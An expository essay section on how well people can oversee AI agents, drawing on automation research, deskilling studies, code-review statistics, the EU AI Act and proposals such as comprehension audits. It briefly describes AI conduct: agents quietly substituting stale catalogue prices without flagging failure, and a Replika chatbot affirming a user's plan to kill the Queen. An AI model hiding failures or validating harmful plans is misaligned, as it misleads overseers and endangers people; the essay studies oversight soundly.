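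## How much the person in charge can still change

METR can question Anthropic's evidence, but only people at Anthropic can retrain its models or switch them off. People with that power can steer a system only if they can reach a control, predict its effect, and use it in time. Researchers know a good deal about how well people do this, because people supervised automatic machinery for decades before anyone supervised AI agents.

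In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants where computers had taken over most of the routine control. Designers who thought operators unreliable automated everything they could. Operators still had to watch the computer and do the jobs that designers could not work out how to automate, such as dealing with emergencies. Operators who take over after something has gone wrong need more skill than ordinary running requires, but they have had less practice than operators had before automation.

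### Reaching the controls

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She thought the operators had a good reason to do this, since people who keep up a skill know they can take over if they have to.

In a large plant, the operator also has to find the right control. Bainbridge thought people needed alarms to get to the right part of a complex plant quickly, but that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse them. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a pipe is slowly clogging and the computer opens a valve a little further every hour to keep the flow steady. The operator sees a normal flow until the valve is fully open, and by then there is nothing left to adjust. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

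AI agents can hide problems in a similar way. An agent that can't open a supplier's website might take the price from an old catalogue, and the purchasing manager would receive a complete table with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

People who supervise an AI system remotely can intervene only while their connection works. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues, 2025) discusses ports where AI schedules ships and cranes while people supervise from elsewhere. If the connection fails, a system that waits for the supervisors may leave ships queuing and burning fuel, while one that keeps to its schedule may not adjust to worsening weather. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest that the AI could take over temporarily and keep a log for the supervisors to check afterwards, but they have not tested this.

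They also warn that supervisors who can't tell why the AI chose a schedule may override it without understanding the situation. These supervisors can change the schedule but can't predict the effect.

### Knowing what a change will do

According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may have become a beginner. When a reading looks odd, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last adjustment was wrong.

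Operators also lose knowledge of how the plant behaves. They learn this by acting on the plant and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

Evidence of similar losses with AI has begun to appear. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills learned for particular tasks, such as arithmetic or flying, from basic cognitive abilities used in almost everything people do, such as working memory and selective attention. Most of the evidence of harm concerns skills.

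One example is a study of doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the doctors had an AI detection tool, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Over the next three months, they had the tool for some patients but not others. Without it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of patients, which would be 60 fewer patients in every 1,000.

The researchers studied existing records, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Doctors used to the tool might also have kept their skill but searched less carefully without it. Cash and colleagues say only that the tool may have led to a loss of skill. Whether doctors lost skill or concentration makes little difference to a patient examined without the tool, but it matters to a hospital choosing between retraining its doctors and changing how they work.

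The way people use AI also affects what they learn. Cash and colleagues describe a study in which high-school students practised a new mathematical concept with one of two AI tools or with none. Students whose tool would solve the problems for them did better in practice than students with no AI, but worse in a later test that everyone took without AI. The other tool acted as a tutor, asking questions and filling gaps instead of giving answers, and its users did no worse in the test than students who had practised without AI.

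People who supervise AI-written software may be losing the skills they need most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI were worse afterwards at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults in it, and on average they did not finish significantly faster.

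Cash and colleagues think basic abilities may be more resilient because they are hard to improve. People who train on a memory task get better at that task but not at much else. But an ability that is hard to improve could still be easy to lose, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. Cash and colleagues leave open how decades of reliance on AI, or reliance that starts in early childhood, would affect these abilities.

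Practice should help if the only problem is that skills fade. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impossible. Similarly, a purchasing manager could do one supplier search in twenty without the agents. Bainbridge also observed that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

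### Having the time

Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Bainbridge pointed out that someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer has no such time to prepare and must act on very little information.

People also can't stay ready by watching. She cites studies showing that when very little is happening, even highly motivated people can't keep watching closely enough to notice changes for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic alarm can detect changes instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken.

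Her solution depended on how fast the process could fail. If it can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a person can shut it down. With less time, a well-practised response may delay the damage. If a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought people should not build the plant.

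With AI agents, people more often run out of time because of the amount of work than because of an emergency. Suppose a company's agents make 100 changes to its software every day, and a careful check of each change takes 15 minutes:

100 × 15 minutes = 1,500 minutes = 25 hours

A person with six hours a day for this work can examine 24 of the changes. To look at all 100, they would have to average 3.6 minutes on each. Checking all of them carefully would take five people.

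If five of the 100 changes contain a serious fault and the reviewer picks 24 at random, they will examine 1.2 of the faulty ones on average, and none on about one day in four. A reviewer who can guess which changes are risky will do better, but if the agents double their output, six hours will be enough to review only 12% of it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a medium-sized software firm that faced this problem. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which another developer normally reviews before it merges. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

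The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many, including some that never merged. Merged pull requests per engineer rose slightly more, to 2.31 times their earlier level. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the researchers could not attribute the whole increase to AI. Their more cautious estimate is that AI raised output to about one and a half times its earlier level.

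The company's pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by half, so each reviewer's load about doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 ≈ 1.67), but the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11 ≈ 9.0). The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and approved roughly twice as many as before without writing anything.

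A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the records can't show how much attention each change got. He and colleagues also found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss faults that nobody had yet noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which had unlimited access to AI tools and a public target to meet.

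Even if quality doesn't fall, fewer people may know the code when developers have too little time to review it. Developers use review to learn from one another's work as well as to find mistakes. A team that reads less of its software will find it harder to predict what a change will do.

Using AI to review AI's work has not made the volume manageable for everyone. The survey and interviews with developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) do not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty. A heavy load may instead lead developers to adopt it. In the survey, 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. A reviewer who can examine 24 out of 100 changes may therefore have let an AI system choose the 24.

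Some people who build AI models say they read very little of their own systems' code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew.

### Whether a person improves the result

If supervisors are short of both practice and time, an AI system might do better without them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which is roughly

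g = (average of the first group − average of the second) ÷ standard deviation

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it, but better than only about 36% of the results from the better of the two alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern, mostly with older kinds of AI. People and AI together did 0.64 better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 study found no such loss in its experiments from 2022 and 2023. The newer analysis, which includes almost none of the same experiments, found a loss again.

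The 2026 result calls for caution because only 171 of its 1,955 measurements included a test of the AI working alone, and results varied widely between experiments. AI agents also carried out the review, from searching for papers to extracting numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 data, the combination of a person and an AI did better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). This difference may help explain why combinations fall short. People in the first group could presumably tell when to ignore the AI, while those in the second often replaced good answers with bad ones. If people lose skill as AI improves, more of them will be in the second group.

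Dividing a task between the person and the AI may help. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that did this performed better, although the researchers warn that other features of those experiments could explain the result. Bainbridge described an experiment in which a system performed worse with computer help, because the operator still made every decision and had the extra work of checking the computer.

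Supervision may still be worthwhile despite these results, because the experiments measure average performance and supervisors are often there to prevent rare disasters. Suppose a purchasing manager's corrections make each of 1,000 orders $10 worse on average, which costs $10,000, but the manager also stops one fraudulent order for $50,000. The company is $40,000 better off, but an experiment with a few dozen ordinary orders would probably record only the loss.

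### When the person is the part that changes

A supervisor can also be manipulable in the other sense, when a system's output reliably changes what the supervisor does. The most common form is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces. A reviewer with 3.6 minutes per change has a strong incentive to do this. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from the 1990s in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

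In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, uses distributed cognition to argue that a false belief can form across a person and a chatbot. In the simpler cases, the chatbot introduces an error and the person builds it into their memories or plans. In others, the false belief begins with the person, and the chatbot affirms it and adds detail.

Her main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow in December 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Over several weeks, he had discussed the plan with Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on Replika. Sarai responded with approval when he said he was a trained assassin, and assured him that the plan could work.

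Osler thinks the chatbot was both a cognitive artifact that helped Chail store and develop his ideas, as a notebook might, and something he could experience as another person who agreed with him. Otto's notebook can contain a mistake, but it can't tell him he is right. People who remember an event together, such as a long-married couple, can correct each other as well as agree, whereas a chatbot that goes along with whatever its user believes won't correct the user's mistakes.

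Nobody can know whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot. Doctors had diagnosed him with delusions and hallucinations, and a single case gives us nothing to compare it with. Osler explains how a conversation could strengthen a belief even if neither side set out to mislead the other. This argument is conceptual, and it would still apply if chatbots made only a small difference to people like Chail.

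A milder version could happen at work. Suppose the purchasing manager mentions suspecting that one supplier delivers late. The agents look for late deliveries and find several, as they might for any large supplier. The manager becomes more confident and asks for a fuller investigation of that supplier's failings. To test for this, the manager could run the same search twice, first saying that the supplier is probably unreliable and then that it is probably excellent. If each report agrees with the opinion the manager gave, the reports are poor evidence about the supplier.

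### Control, blame and the law

Xu (2025) argues in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* that people should keep final authority over decisions when they work with AI. But a reviewer with this authority who approves 100 changes in six hours may not have influenced any of them.

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from debates about weapons that select their own targets, where critics feared that a person might do no more than press a button when a light came on. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control, which they called tracking and tracing.

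The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The purchasing manager asks for certified suppliers because uncertified parts might be dangerous. If a firm lost its certificate last week and the agents recommend it from an old list, they have followed the wording of the instruction as best they could, but their choice no longer tracks the manager's reason for giving it.

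The tracing condition requires that people can trace what the system does back to at least one human who helped design or use it. That person has to understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. A designer could meet the condition even if the user doesn't.

Neither condition requires anyone to step in at the moment of action. A well-designed airbag could meet both, although no driver has time to control it. Meaningful human control can therefore exist even when a particular person cannot intervene, as long as other people did their work properly beforehand.

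An organisation can easily fake tracing, because it can always attach a name to a decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone". The human operator takes the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots responded by flying the aircraft into a stall. They made serious mistakes, but they also had to take over without warning, at night, in conditions that the autopilot normally handled, much as Bainbridge had described. An explanation that considers only the pilots' mistakes leaves out the people who put them in that position.

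A software reviewer could end up in a similar position. If a faulty change brings down a company's service, the records will show who approved it, but probably not that the reviewer had 99 other changes to review that day. The reviewer meets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition only if they understood what they were approving.

Under *Article 14* of the EU AI Act (European Commission, current text), developers must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. These include many systems that screen job applicants, but probably not one that searches for suppliers of steel bolts.

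*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises what the people overseeing a high-risk system should be able to do. They should understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They should also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system safely with a button or something similar. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

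These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

Article 14 covers access well, since it requires a way to override and stop the system. It deals with prediction by requiring that overseers can understand the system. It is weaker on time, because it sets no minimum time for a person to consider each decision. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on the companies that provide AI systems, and so failing to deal adequately with the design and working conditions that cause over-reliance. Even if a developer supplies an excellent stop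 button, the employer using the system may still expect 100 approvals a day.

### Steering by goals and limits

Captains and managers usually direct a system without following what it does in detail, although much of the discussion above assumes that a supervisor has to. A captain orders a new course without checking each bearing, and a manager sets a budget without reading every receipt. A person could control AI agents in the same way, by choosing their goals, limiting what they may do, and deciding in advance when they must stop.

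Some developers already expect to work like this. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describing a stage of AI use in which hundreds or thousands of agents run at once and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". No large organisation could function if its leaders had to understand every step, so failing to understand every step can't by itself mean that a leader has lost control.

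Bainbridge accepted part of this. She thought that when a computer decides faster than a person can, and takes more into account, the person can judge only whether its decisions are acceptable overall. But if people gave the decision to the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, she found it unclear how a human could judge which of its decisions to accept.

The difficulty is smaller when the result is easier to judge than the work behind it. A manager who orders bolts can measure them when they arrive, without knowing how the agents found the supplier, and the captain can check the ship's position by looking at the shore. Setting goals gives a person much less control if the result takes years to appear, as with advice on where to build a factory, or if the only evidence of success is a report by the same agents.

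Limits have to hold whatever the agents decide. If the manager writes "spend no more than $5,000" in an instruction, an agent may shorten it, misread it or fail to pass it on. A payment system that rejects any larger order is much more dependable. The manager also has to limit the right thing. Twenty orders of $4,900 would all pass and cost $98,000 in total, so the manager probably needs a daily limit too. The program that sold futures in the 2010 flash crash followed a strict limit on its share of trading, but that limit did not depend on price.

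Stopping rules have to take effect before the damage is done. If agents place an order every two minutes and the manager checks once an hour, they can place 30 orders before anyone notices a problem. A rule that pauses all buying after three unusual orders would stop them within minutes. The five-second pause on the futures exchange came from a rule of this kind. The manager still has to decide what counts as unusual, and a pause does nothing about an order the company can't cancel.

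Captains also have the advantage of a crew that can use judgment about an order. A sailor told to hold a course will report a fishing boat ahead, even if the captain never mentioned fishing boats. Agents may do something similar, but Anthropic's engineers found that they had to spell out for them objectives and boundaries that experienced colleagues might have taken for granted. The person in charge has to anticipate whatever the agents can't sensibly fill in for themselves.

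To set good goals and limits, someone has to understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check that someone at an AI company does. Independent experts would choose a piece of research or software and question the people responsible for it. Those people would have to explain, without help from AI, its design, how it behaves and why they made it that way. No single person would need to know everything, as long as somebody could answer on each important point. Nobody would have to explain the inner workings of a model beyond what the field understands. If the team failed, the company would have to hold back any release that depended on the work until the team had fixed the problem.

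The auditors would need to examine only a sample. If a share f of all projects would fail, and failures are independent, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one in twenty would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and it takes 90 to reach 99%. These audits are therefore good at revealing that a company has broadly lost track of its own work, but they could easily miss a single badly understood project.

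The proposal is untested, and an audit would show only that people understood the work. They might still lack the time or authority to act on what they know. But the audit would measure their understanding, which a company can lose even while its output, sales and test scores rise.

Control by goals also depends on skills that AI may erode. A manager who bought parts for ten years before using AI agents may know that a quote 40% below the others often leaves out shipping or comes from a firm in trouble, and can tell the agents to flag such quotes. Someone who has only read the agents' reports may not know to give that instruction.
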